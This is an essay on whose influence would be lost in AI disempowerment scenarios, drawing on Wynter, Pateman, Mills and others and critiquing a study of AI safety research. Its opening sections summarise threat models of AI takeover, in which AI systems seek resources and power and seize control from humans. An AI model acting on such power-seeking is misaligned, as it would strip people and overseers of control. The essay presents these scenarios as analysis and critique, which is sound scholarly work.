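# Whose influence is lost in AI disempowerment scenarios when human control was never equally shared

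## What humans would lose in AI disempowerment scenarios

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), disempowerment means people losing their ability to command resources or affect outcomes that matter to them. Researchers who warn of it usually say that "humanity" could lose control of its economies, states and cultures, suddenly or over many years, to AI systems or to the few people who command them. Yet people have never shared that control equally. A colonial governor had more influence over society than the people he governed, and a husband had more than his wife in a country where only men could vote. Saying that humanity would lose control therefore leaves open whose influence would be lost.

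Feminist and critical-race scholars have based an objection on the question of whose influence would be lost. Answering it requires care about what people would lose, because the researchers who warn of disempowerment use similar names for several different losses.

### Three scenarios

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from all humans. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) lays out the usual argument that this could happen. Developers may build AI systems that choose their actions to promote some goal. Many such systems would have reason to gather money, technology and energy, which help with almost any goal. If they outnumbered people and outperformed them at many tasks, they might well succeed. Bales does not predict a takeover. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he expects people to act against the risk.

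In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power, until these systems no longer depend on humans or are accountable to them. Each step can look sensible to the person who takes it, as when a firm or ministry buys software because it costs less than staff. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped develop the idea, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals.

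In extreme power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to make all the important decisions, and everyone else loses their say. Rose Hadshar described this scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She points out that large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, and whoever leads such an enterprise has to convince its workers that it is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce could go ahead without convincing them.

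By Hadshar's figures, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. She calls this inequality a problem in its own right, but she thinks a good deal of power is still widely distributed. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. She worries that AI could end this distribution of power.

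Hadshar acknowledges that the scenarios overlap. The forces that could gradually disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave a few in control, and some of the methods AI systems might use to seize power would work equally well for the people who control those systems. The scenarios differ most clearly in who ends up with power. No human holds power after an AI takeover, while a few do after an extreme concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment covers a range of outcomes, the most extreme of which is the disempowerment of everyone.

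### How people could lose influence by degrees

The fullest argument for the gradual scenario comes from Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025), who first circulated it in January and presented it in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument consists of six claims, each of which relies on the ones before.

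Kulveit and colleagues describe governments, markets and other large systems as responding to human action and shaping everyone's future. They hold that these systems currently serve human preferences fairly well, although nothing in the systems' nature guarantees it. This claim is about humans in general, and it is the one that critics who doubt that humans share control have most reason to dispute.

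Kulveit and colleagues next argue that these systems serve people because people influence them both explicitly and implicitly. People exert explicit influence on purpose, for example by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. They have implicit influence because a system needs their labour, taxes, military service or compliance. In the economy, a shopper who boycotts a clothing company uses explicit influence. The company's machinists have implicit influence because it must pay them enough to turn up, even if they never think of themselves as steering the economy. In the state, citizens exert explicit influence by voting. A government that depends on their taxes and military service also has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even in a country without elections. In culture, people choose what to read, watch and teach their children. Beliefs and customs have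 also, until now, needed human minds to carry them, so a custom that ruined its carriers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society run without it.

The argument is then that if an economy or a state relies less on human labour and thought, people's implicit influence shrinks directly. Their explicit influence shrinks too, because the deliberate ways they exert it often depend on their being needed. For example, workers whom nobody needs can't apply pressure by withholding their labour, and consumers without wages have little spending to move elsewhere. The economy or state may then drift away from what people want.

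The fourth claim is that markets and states already sometimes reward outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. For instance, a business that profits from compulsive use of its product could become much better at getting people to use it compulsively.

The fifth claim is that the systems are too entangled for people to count on using one to repair another, for example by voting to tax automated firms and share out the proceeds. Economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power, and shifts in culture change how people vote and spend. Trouble in one system therefore tends to spread to the others.

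Finally, if the systems drift together, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to be effectively irreversible, so they count it as an existential catastrophe (an event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects) even if nobody dies at the outset.

AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence falls, though their lives may stay comfortable or even improve. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. In the economy, people might grow richer every year while AI systems own and direct nearly everything of consequence, which would be relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if automated industry bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford food and heating. A state might keep protecting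 its citizens while making laws they can neither understand nor affect, or it might stop protecting them and take their property for uses it considers more important. In culture, AI systems might communicate mostly with each other while people contribute little, or people might live amid beliefs and entertainment that seriously harm them.

How much humans would lose depends largely on whether explicit influence can outlast implicit influence. Retired people offer some evidence that it can, since they supply no labour but in many democracies keep their pensions and votes. This evidence is weak, because they live in states that still depend on other people's work, and the scenario concerns a state that depends on nobody's. The argument as a whole is a forecast from incentives that no society has yet tested. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* records disagreement over how serious the problem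 is, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario depicts society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

### Power over people and power to act

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans might gradually lose influence. Bales focuses more on what humans would lose as a result, and he identifies three separate things.

Bales starts from a distinction in political philosophy between having power over someone and dominating them. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. This need not be bad. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. Bales calls power over someone domination when it is illegitimate. He mostly leaves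 open what makes it illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people subject to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a master dominates a slave even if he never gives an order, because he could give one at any time. Bales takes no side on this and concentrates on cases in which AI systems actually use their power.

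A person has power to act to the extent that they can do a broad range of things. Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life, and he calls losing that capacity incapacitation. People who can no longer get food and shelter, or form social ties, are incapacitated in this sense whether or not anyone gives them orders.

The remaining form, disenfranchisement, concerns humanity as a species. In Bales's sense, humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is much broader than the usual sense of lacking the vote. Disenfranchisement would rule out steering civilisation by democratic consultation or by the whims of a single human dictator. So humanity is not disenfranchised as long as one human is in command. Bales acknowledges in a note that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs morally from a loss of democratic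 control, but he mostly sets aside the question of which losses people should regret.

These forms of disempowerment can occur separately. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, while AI systems fill the rest of the Milky Way with their own civilisation. Nobody in that future need suffer domination or incapacitation, yet humanity has no say in the broadest course of events. Conversely, a human tyrant's subjects may be dominated and have too little to eat, but on Bales's definition humanity is still not disenfranchised. In Bales's terms, the absolute loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is close to incapacitation, while the relative loss looks more like disenfranchisement.

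Bales argues that domination always has a victim, because illegitimate power over others comes at their expense, but that someone can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to act, in the form of money and technology that help with almost any goal. In Bales's view, concluding from it that humans must lose whatever AI gains confuses the two meanings of "power".

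Bales suggests two ways AI systems could disempower people. They might take resources that people need, or they might use what they have acquired to control people. Both are more likely if the systems' goals have no limits of time or scale. A stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one that must make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could use all of them. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have such unlimited goals, but he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative.

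### Control as setting and achieving goals

Much of the public debate is about control rather than power, often without a definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to achieve them reliably. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, and luck does not count, so nobody controls a lottery by winning it. Control in this sense does not have to be control over something else. Chin and colleagues would say that a farmer who has a good harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook lacks control where it matters to him.

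On one account, whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and parts they rely on must work toward roughly the same goals. AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything itself. For example, if litigants flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court may lose its ability to reach sound verdicts even though a human judge still decides the cases.

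Under this definition, control is relative to who holds it, so one group can be in control in a situation where another has lost it. Chin and colleagues add that in social, political and economic life, which goals a person can attain depends on who that person is and what resources they have. Control is also relative to the level at which decisions are made. A delivery company sets the routes and deadlines, while its drivers decide how to handle the road and the parcels. If the company gives all scheduling to software that drivers cannot question, its control over deliveries may grow while the drivers lose control over their working day. Whether humans have lost control therefore depends on which humans are meant and what they are supposed to control.

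Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity as a whole fits the definition awkwardly. It has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives, and no designed cycle of observing and acting. Its goals emerge as billions of people and many institutions interact through markets, culture and the competition of ideas. They nonetheless judge that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history. Their best example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, the bans worked, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. They also cite the development goals that the United Nations has set on humanity's behalf. Their counterexample is war, in which humanity works against its own betterment.

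Chin and colleagues argue that, at this scale, humans would lose control mostly through many small and often reasonable delegations. Humans could also lose control over how their goals form, if AI systems decide which ideas reach them. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative positions. The shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can change opinions, but Chin and colleagues are extrapolating when they apply it to the goals of the whole species.

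The ozone case suits Chin and colleagues' purpose because a thinning ozone layer threatened nearly everyone, so one can speak of humanity's goal without asking whose goal it was. Few political questions involve such a widely shared threat. They insist that control always belongs to someone in particular, but they treat humanity as a single holder of control and do not divide it into groups with more or less.

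A later analysis compresses the matter further. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, together with any realistic means of getting it back. People might survive and even prosper under it. To describe how much influence remains at a time *t*, they use a single number:

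$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0, 1]$$

Sienicki and Sienicki's score for human influence runs from 0, meaning no meaningful influence, to 1, meaning strong and effective influence. They offer the number as shorthand and do not claim to have calibrated it. They distinguish it from the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss of influence once a hazardous process has begun, because a low score today might still be reversible. They also concede that the score leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people, and that anyone who wanted to measure it would have to settle this first. A score of 0.6 could describe a world in which nearly everyone has a moderate say, or one in which a minority decides almost everything.

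## Who has counted as fully human

Anyone who measures how much influence humanity has left must first assume that everyone counts as part of it. Several feminist, Black and anticolonial thinkers doubt that the word "human" has ever included everyone. They argue that powerful people modelled the idea of the human on themselves but used it as though it covered everyone. Most of them were not writing about AI, but critics of AI safety research have since used their ideas.

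### How Man came to stand for the human

The Jamaican novelist and theorist Sylvia Wynter makes the most far-reaching version of the argument in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003). She argues that Western societies treat one kind of person, the Western bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. She calls this figure "Man" and the substitution his "overrepresentation", and she traces how it came about from the medieval Church to the present.

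Wynter starts from the idea that every society has a working answer to what a human being is. People absorb the answer from religion, stories and schooling, and they use it to judge who is a good man or woman of their kind. They tend to forget that people made it up, and instead credit it to gods, ancestors, nature or evolution. The ranks in their society then seem to come from the same source.

People in medieval western Europe defined being fully human in religious terms. A human was a sinner who needed redemption through the Church, and celibate priests ranked above lay people because they had renounced the flesh. Educated Europeans saw the same order in the sky, where perfect heavens circled a base and motionless earth. Heretics, infidels and pagans fell short of this Christian idea of a human.

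Renaissance scholars offered lay people a better position. In the fifteenth century, the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola retold the story of Adam without the Fall. In his version, God places Adam at the midpoint of creation and leaves him free to sink to the level of the beasts or rise, through reason, towards the angels. Wynter sees this as the beginning of Man in his first form, a rational subject of the state who shows his reason by obeying its laws. She thinks the change brought real gains, because it helped free astronomy, and later other sciences, from religious doctrine. But once reason replaced redemption as the mark of a proper human, Europeans began to define themselves against people they considered irrational.

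Conquest gave Spain's rulers a motive to class some people as less than fully human, because they needed a legal title to the Americas. Church doctrine let Christian kings take the lands of people who had refused Christ, but nobody had preached to the peoples of the Americas, so they had not refused him. Spanish expeditions therefore carried a document, the Requirement, to read aloud to them. Those who accepted the king and the faith would not be harmed, and those who refused could expect war and enslavement. The Cenú people reportedly replied that the Pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his.

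King Ferdinand had also asked jurists and theologians for better grounds for conquest. They found these grounds in Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature, which the Scottish theologian John Mair had applied to the Americas. A conqueror who relied on this claim no longer had to show that the conquered had done anything wrong, only what they were like.

The royal historian Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended this view at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551 against the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas. Sepúlveda wrote that Indigenous Americans were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults and women to men, and almost as monkeys are to men. He took Aztec human sacrifice as proof that they lacked natural reason. Las Casas answered that the Aztecs reasoned from a mistaken belief about the gods and thought the sacrifices served the common good. Wynter holds that Sepúlveda's view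 won in practice. In her account, Europeans placed Africans lower still, as a link between humans and apes, and went on enslaving them after Spain declared Indigenous Americans legally free.

Wynter argues that from the late eighteenth century, middle-class thinkers redefined Man as an economic and biological being. The model human was now a breadwinner or investor who had mastered scarcity, and after Darwin his success seemed to show that evolution had selected him. The colonised, the jobless, the poor and, above all, Black people seemed to be those it had not selected. Wynter admires Darwin's biology but objects when people use evolution, as they once used God, to explain why some people are rich and others poor.

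People who overrepresent Man see other ways of life as failures to be Man rather than as different ways of being human. They also mistake Man's welfare for everyone's. Wynter says that what passes for the well-being of the species is really the well-being of the Western and westernised middle classes. She contrasts this outlook with that of medieval Christians, who at least recognised that other peoples had gods, even if false ones. Her essay opens with a quotation from Robert Edgar, who wrote in support of debt relief that lenders had made poor countries wait six years or more while they put their economies in order. The lenders saw this as common sense, but six years is the whole of a child's primary schooling.

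Wynter draws mostly on theological disputes, plays, scientific classifications and school curricula. These are good evidence of how educated Europeans justified conquest and slavery, but weaker evidence for her larger claim that modern Western societies, by something like a law of nature, have to keep Black people at the bottom. She argues for that claim largely by analogy with the medieval ranking of priests over lay people, but an analogy cannot show that a ranking had to persist.

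### Who has had a chance to be human

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti opens *The Posthuman* (2013) by writing that not everyone can be sure of having always been human, and that some people are not fully human in others' eyes even now. By "human" she means a figure familiar from the Enlightenment, whom she describes in the words of the theorist Cary Wolfe as Descartes's thinking subject, a member of Kant's community of reasonable beings, and a citizen who holds rights and owns property. A wife who could neither vote nor own property was not yet human in this sense.

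Braidotti's claim proves more about power for some parts of the definition than for others. Citizenship, rights and property are forms of power, so anyone who lacks them necessarily lacks some power. But someone judged to lack reason could still be powerful, as when a queen whom philosophers thought irrational commanded an army. Braidotti combines all these criteria in one figure, and a reader has to separate them before drawing conclusions about influence.

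Braidotti rejects humanism but firmly distinguishes this from hatred of human beings. In her Yale lectures, *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), she asked whose crisis people mean when they say the human is in crisis. She doubted that an undifferentiated "we" shares it and suspected that some of the alarm comes from a fear of losing privileges. She named refugees who try to cross the Mediterranean among the people treated as less than human.

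In *Race After Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) was responding to enthusiasts who hope that big data and AI will let people live beyond the human mind and body, and even beyond racism. She wrote that such posthumanist visions "assume that we have all had a chance to be human." The posthumanists she described want to transcend the body, whereas Braidotti uses the word for her own attempt to do philosophy without the Enlightenment's figure of Man. Benjamin and Braidotti still agree that people cannot move beyond a status they never had.

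Benjamin also explains how Americans could declare that all men were created equal while holding millions of people in bondage. They claimed that enslaved people lacked humanity and so had never been eligible for equal rights. She adds that an openly despotic society does not need such an elaborate story. On this account, denying people's humanity is an excuse that societies need most when they profess equality.

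The excuse can outlast slavery. In *Ferguson is the Future*, an essay and short story about police violence, Benjamin finds something perverse in the demand for ever more proof of injustice, as if subjugated people had to keep applying for admission to the category "human". In *Race After Technology*, she also says that few people have a genuine say in the world they are forced to live in. This claim is about influence and would need its own evidence even if everyone agreed on who is human.

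### Agreements among some people over others

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills use the idea of a social contract to connect the category with power more directly. Philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau justified government by imagining that free and equal individuals had agreed to set it up. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman, a political theorist, argued that this is only half of the story, and that the other half is an agreement among men that gives them authority over women.

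Pateman reads the social contract as a pact between brothers. The sons overthrow their fathers' rule and become equals in public life, and each gains rights over a wife at home. Most of the classic theorists held that women by nature lacked the capacities of a free individual and so could not be parties to the pact. Yet the same theorists expected women to enter one contract, marriage, in which a wife exchanged obedience for protection.

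Pateman thinks this contradiction reveals what the theory hides. If women could not make contracts, they could not have agreed to marry, and if they could, men had no ground for leaving them out of the original agreement. Women therefore entered civil society as wives and subordinates, not as individuals. Pateman uses the brothers' pact as the contract theorists used theirs, to explain what kind of authority people accept as legitimate, and does not claim that the brothers ever met.

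*The Racial Contract* (Mills, 1997) applies Pateman's approach to race. Mills argues that the individuals in mainstream contract theory all look equal because the theory tacitly assumes that each is a white adult male. He defines the racial contract as a set of formal or informal agreements among people counted as white under shifting racial criteria. These agreements class everyone else as subpersons, meaning humans of a different and inferior moral status, who have a subordinate civil standing in the states that whites rule. Mills regards the racial contract as a historical fact, which whites established through conquest, law and custom and enforced with violence.

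A group's standing could decide whether it kept its land. According to Mills, settlers in America, Australia and South Africa began by calling the land empty. If they admitted that people lived there, they denied that those people had improved it. Later they could say that hardly any of the inhabitants were left. Officials in the Australian colonies treated all land as waste land that belonged to the Crown. Indigenous people who survived had partial or no membership in the new political community, which made them foreigners in their own country. Mills sees a related pattern in American inner cities, where residents may get worse schools, repairs and police protection than people in white districts.

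Mills's definition equates whites with full persons only after "making due allowance for gender differentiation". That allowance is large, because a settler's wife was subordinate under the contract that Pateman describes, yet shared in the land and standing that whites had taken from others. No single line therefore divides people with full standing from people without it. Pateman and Mills add to Wynter's history by explaining how an idea about people turns into power over them, which happens when those who hold the idea also decide who may own property, vote or refuse consent.

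### Whether oppressors see their victims as human

The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that people must deny others' humanity to dominate them. In *Down Girl* (2017), a study of misogyny, she criticises a view she calls humanism. On this view, people treat others brutally because they fail to see them as fellow human beings, and would mostly stop if they did.

Manne points out that to recognise someone as human is also to recognise a possible rival, enemy, usurper or traitor. Only a human being can be insolent, or can owe affection and withhold it. One of her cases is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He left a long complaint that women had given other men the love and attention he thought they owed him. To resent them for this, he had to credit them with minds and choices of their own. Manne concludes that misogynists often see women as human but believe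 they owe their care to men.

Wynter's own history partly supports Manne. Sepúlveda's list of inferiors included women and children, whom no Spaniard took for another species. Las Casas, who defended Indigenous Americans as rational souls, once recommended bringing enslaved Africans to replace them as labourers. According to Wynter, he did so because he believed that slavers had acquired the Africans lawfully under the Church's rules, and he bitterly repented when he learned otherwise. He could propose enslaving Africans without thinking them less than human. The Spanish crown, likewise, wanted the land before it looked for a theory about the inhabitants to justify seizing it.

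Defenders of the theory have two good replies. First, Mills defines subpersons as humans. A slaveholder could know that the people he owned could think, plan and hate him, and still class them as people without rights. Second, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people who dehumanise others often think of them as human and subhuman at once. If he is right, a killer who humiliates his victims may also sincerely regard them as vermin.

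Manne's objection still weakens the idea that people dominate others because they do not see them as human. Greed, rivalry and resentment often explain domination better. The denial of full humanity explains more about how an unequal order lasts, especially among people who profess equality, than about how it starts. Wynter cites the educator Carter G. Woodson, who wrote in 1933 that American schools credited white people's ancestors with everything worth doing and Black people's ancestors with nothing. Such lessons could keep white children confident of their place and Black children doubtful of theirs, whatever their teachers believed about who was human.

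### Rebuilding the idea of the human

Humanists in the more usual sense believe in the equal worth of all people. They object that anyone who criticizes Europeans for not counting others as fully human must already believe that those others are fully human. The critics therefore seem to rely on the inclusive idea they attack.

Wynter largely accepts this. Her subtitle begins "Towards the Human, After Man", and she sets the interests of Man against the well-being and autonomy of the whole species. She draws on Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique and a leading critic of colonialism. Fanon saw that pupils in Martinique's French colonial schools learned to look down on Africans and hence on themselves. He concluded that society, and not only biology, shapes what people take themselves to be. Wynter infers that people who have made one idea of the human can make another, and she calls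 for a new science of how they do it. Fanon ended *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) by accusing Europeans of talking endlessly about man while they murdered men everywhere, but he still asked his readers to try to create a new man.

Other critics keep the ideal too. Benjamin opens *Race After Technology* with Fanon's wish that the tool should never possess the man, changing "man" to "human". In *Black Rights/White Wrongs*, a later collection of essays, Mills seeks a liberalism without racial exclusions. In the chapter "Occupy Liberalism!", he argues that radicals can reclaim liberal ideals that white thinkers had applied mainly to themselves.

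Not everyone reads the critique as a repair. Global Social Theory, a reference site, quotes the scholar Katherine McKittrick, who describes Wynter as undoing and unsettling Western conceptions of the human, "not replacing or occupying" them. That fits Wynter's suspicion of any single model of humanity better than it fits her call for a new account of what humans are. Braidotti treats a return to universalism as only one possible response to the present. She sympathizes more with those who would reduce human arrogance and acknowledge their solidarity with other people. Even so, she speaks of people as being in this together, though divided and far from alike.

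Few of these critics want to stop speaking of humanity altogether, which is the position the humanist objection answers. Their main complaint is that people have often used "humanity" to mean only themselves, and the objection does little to answer that.

### Being left out and lacking influence

Whether a group counts as fully human depends on how others think of it and what status they assign it. People who are denied that status may still have influence, meaning they can affect outcomes that matter to them, and people who are granted it may have none. Many people have lacked both, and Pateman and Mills describe how low status can deprive people of influence.

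Wynter describes how, when Europeans arrived in the Congo, people there saw white skin as a monstrous departure from the human norm. This did not make the Europeans powerless, because the Congolese did not rule them. People lose influence in this way only when those who look down on them can act on that opinion, for instance through laws, armies or control of land.

People can also gain recognition without gaining much say. By the late 1530s, Indigenous Americans were legally free vassals of the Spanish crown, as Spaniards were, but with a lower rank. In practice, settlers still forced many of them to work.

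A better-known case is the rule in the United States constitution that counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when setting how many seats in Congress, and so how many votes for president, each state would have. Benjamin quotes the activist Yeshimabeit Milner, who says that this decision about the worth of Black lives is embedded in the electoral college. Delegates from slaveholding states wanted to count each enslaved person as a whole person, which would have given slaveholders more power and still left enslaved people without a vote.

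A group may therefore have had influence even if philosophers, priests or lawmakers thought of it as less than human. To establish that it had none, one would have to find out whether its members could vote, own land, bargain over their work or make their rulers afraid of them.

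## The objection to saying that humanity would lose control

Critics of AI safety research have turned doubts about the word "human" into an objection to saying that humanity would lose control to AI. As an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that humanity would lose control implies that humanity has control now.
2. A collective has control only if its members generally share in it.
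3. Marginalised groups have not shared in it.
4. So the only people who would lose control are those who held it, and talk of "humanity" presents their loss as everyone's.

An imaginary village shows the argument's appeal. A landlord decides which fields get water from a canal. His tenants dig and repair the channels but have no say in where the water goes. Then a company installs automatic gates and takes over from him. It would be odd to tell the tenants that the village had lost control of its water, because only the landlord had controlled it.

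The conclusion combines two claims. The first is that people cannot lose control they never had, which follows from the meaning of "lose". The second is that those who warn about AI present a loss for some as a loss for all, which needs evidence from their writing. No single scholar sets out the whole argument, but several supply parts of it, often while writing about something other than control.

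### Critics of the word "we"

Syed Mustafa Ali, a scholar at the Open University in Britain, has long questioned who "we" are in predictions about AI. In earlier work, he objected when Robert Geraci, who studies religion and AI, wrote that visions of AI reflect "our" religious concerns. Ali thought Geraci had presented Western concerns as universal. He also suggested that warnings of existential risk might be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant.

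Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, extends this reading. He describes the modern world as a racial hierarchy, with the West at its centre, that Europeans began to build after Columbus's voyages. He uses "White Crisis" for the recurring situation in which non-white people contest white dominance and many white people feel threatened. He sees AI as one response to it. He argues that as more people win recognition as human, white people look to technology to become more than human and so stay above them. Ali calls the existential risk from AI "purported" and suggests thinking of AI itself as white supremacy.

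Ali does not deny that AI could control people, and writes that, on some readings, it is taking on the power to watch, sort and kill them. One can infer, though Ali does not, that people whom Europeans ranked as less than human would not lose control to AI, because they would pass from one form of domination to another.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticise the ideals behind AI safety in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics and argue that they inherited its ideas about IQ and intelligence. The movements promise a technological paradise and warn that the same technology could destroy humanity. In Gebru and Torres's view, this warning has spurred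 the movements' members to build the technology first. Their argument is about whose idea of a good future guides the field, which is a separate question from who has steered the world until now.

Researchers often use "existential risk" for anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once defined it as anything that would prevent "technological maturity", meaning close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In a 2023 Truthdig essay, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres objects that this is a narrow Western vision that takes no account of what Muslims, feminists or disabled people, for instance, might want from the future.

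In everyday speech, however, an existential risk is a danger that everyone will die. Torres thinks everyone should care about that, but doubts that anyone has explained how AI could cause it. The objection therefore has little force against warnings of extinction, because extinction would kill everyone, whether or not they had shared control. It has more force against warnings that humanity would lose a potential that only some people value.

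Silva and Oduro come closest to stating the objection's conclusion. They apply Wynter's account of how one kind of man came to stand for all humans, and argue that the scope of safety research determines whose well-being stands for humanity's. In their account, the field treats harm as catastrophe if it would reach Wynter's figure of Man, but treats harm to Black people as bias. This argument is about who suffers harm, and a person can be safe without controlling anything. It supports the claim about control only if researchers who overlook a group's suffering also overlook its lack of power. Silva and Oduro do not argue for that premise, though it is plausible.

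Silva and Oduro's discussion of AI companies' safety frameworks is more closely related to control. In these frameworks, a company commits itself to act if a model becomes dangerous enough. Companies write them internally, without democratic deliberation. Most set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. The two exceptions Silva and Oduro name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Their complaint here is about influence, because a few firms decide which dangers require action.

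### What safety researchers write about

Silva and Oduro also tried to measure whose harm safety researchers write about. They collected the main-track papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences, four in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three in AI ethics. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained.

Language models coded the papers using only their titles and abstracts. One model sorted every paper into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, and 8,374 looked like ethics or safety. A related model then rated how central that concern was to each paper, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded the methods used and whether the abstract mentioned race or harm to people. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable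 systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it determines which risks the companies act on under their frameworks.

They also stated which results would have shown they were wrong, such as research on race growing alongside safety research at the mainstream technical conferences, or researchers describing racial harm in the language of safety.

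Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, 6 of them incidentally. None named Black or African-diaspora communities, whereas 77 ethics papers did.

Across both fields, 254 papers focused on race. More than half of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 described the racial harm in safety terms. Some researchers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but they also presented their work as ethics.

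AI safety and AI ethics researchers also rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, while roughly 1% studied people and even fewer examined deployed systems or carried out audits. Ethics researchers used these last three methods about six to twelve times as often. Researchers who document harm to Black communities rely on them even more.

Silva and Oduro's striking finding that no safety paper names Black communities is partly a product of their definitions. They classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. They acknowledge this and say they rest their case on three measures that do not depend on the classification: how often safety papers engage with race, where papers about race appear, and the words used to describe the harm. But the first measure does depend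 on it, because the rules had already moved most work on racial bias out of the safety group. The other two measures are stronger evidence.

Most safety papers are also about models rather than people. Almost three-quarters concern the inner workings of models, attacks that expose their weaknesses, or training that makes them behave as intended. Only 246 mention harm to people or social groups. An abstract about a model's inner workings will rarely name any community, white or Black. But the gap remains even when safety papers that don't mention harm to people are left out. At most two safety papers treat race as more than incidental, which is under 1% of those 246, while between 5% and 7% of ethics papers focus on race each year.

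Silva and Oduro conclude that catastrophe differs from bias in who is harmed, not in how severe the harm is. Their count cannot establish this because they did not measure severity. The conclusion is also in some tension with their finding that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, concerned control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Researchers preoccupied with catastrophes that threaten the powerful would presumably have written more about these topics, although some of the work on interpreting and training models may address such catastrophes indirectly.

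The coding seems reliable on race and less so elsewhere. A second language model agreed almost perfectly about which papers name Black communities. The models agreed only moderately, after a correction for chance, on whether a paper was concerned enough with safety or ethics to stay in the study. One of the two authors reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. The review also found that the model had missed some abstracts that refer to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients", so the true number is probably above 77. The study misses any discussion of race in the body of a paper. It also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and reports, which contain much of the writing on disempowerment, such as Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours.

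The study measures what researchers pay attention to, not who holds influence. Even if every safety paper named Black communities, those communities would not gain votes or jobs as a result. The results give some support to the charge that the field treats certain people's losses as everyone's, but they are not evidence about whether marginalised groups have shared in control.

### Whether the warnings assume that humanity has control

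The objection assumes that anyone who warns of losing control must think humanity has it. Chin and colleagues do think so, and Kulveit and colleagues sometimes write as though they agree, as when they warn of a "loss of control of our own civilization". But their argument requires only that economies, states and cultures respond to what people do and depend on their work and cooperation. For example, a state can depend on millions of taxpayers who have never jointly controlled it.

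Kulveit and colleagues limit their claim further in their first footnote, which defines the "alignment" of an economy or state as how far it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that economies or states do this completely or in every instance, and they decline to argue about whether present systems are ethical or just.

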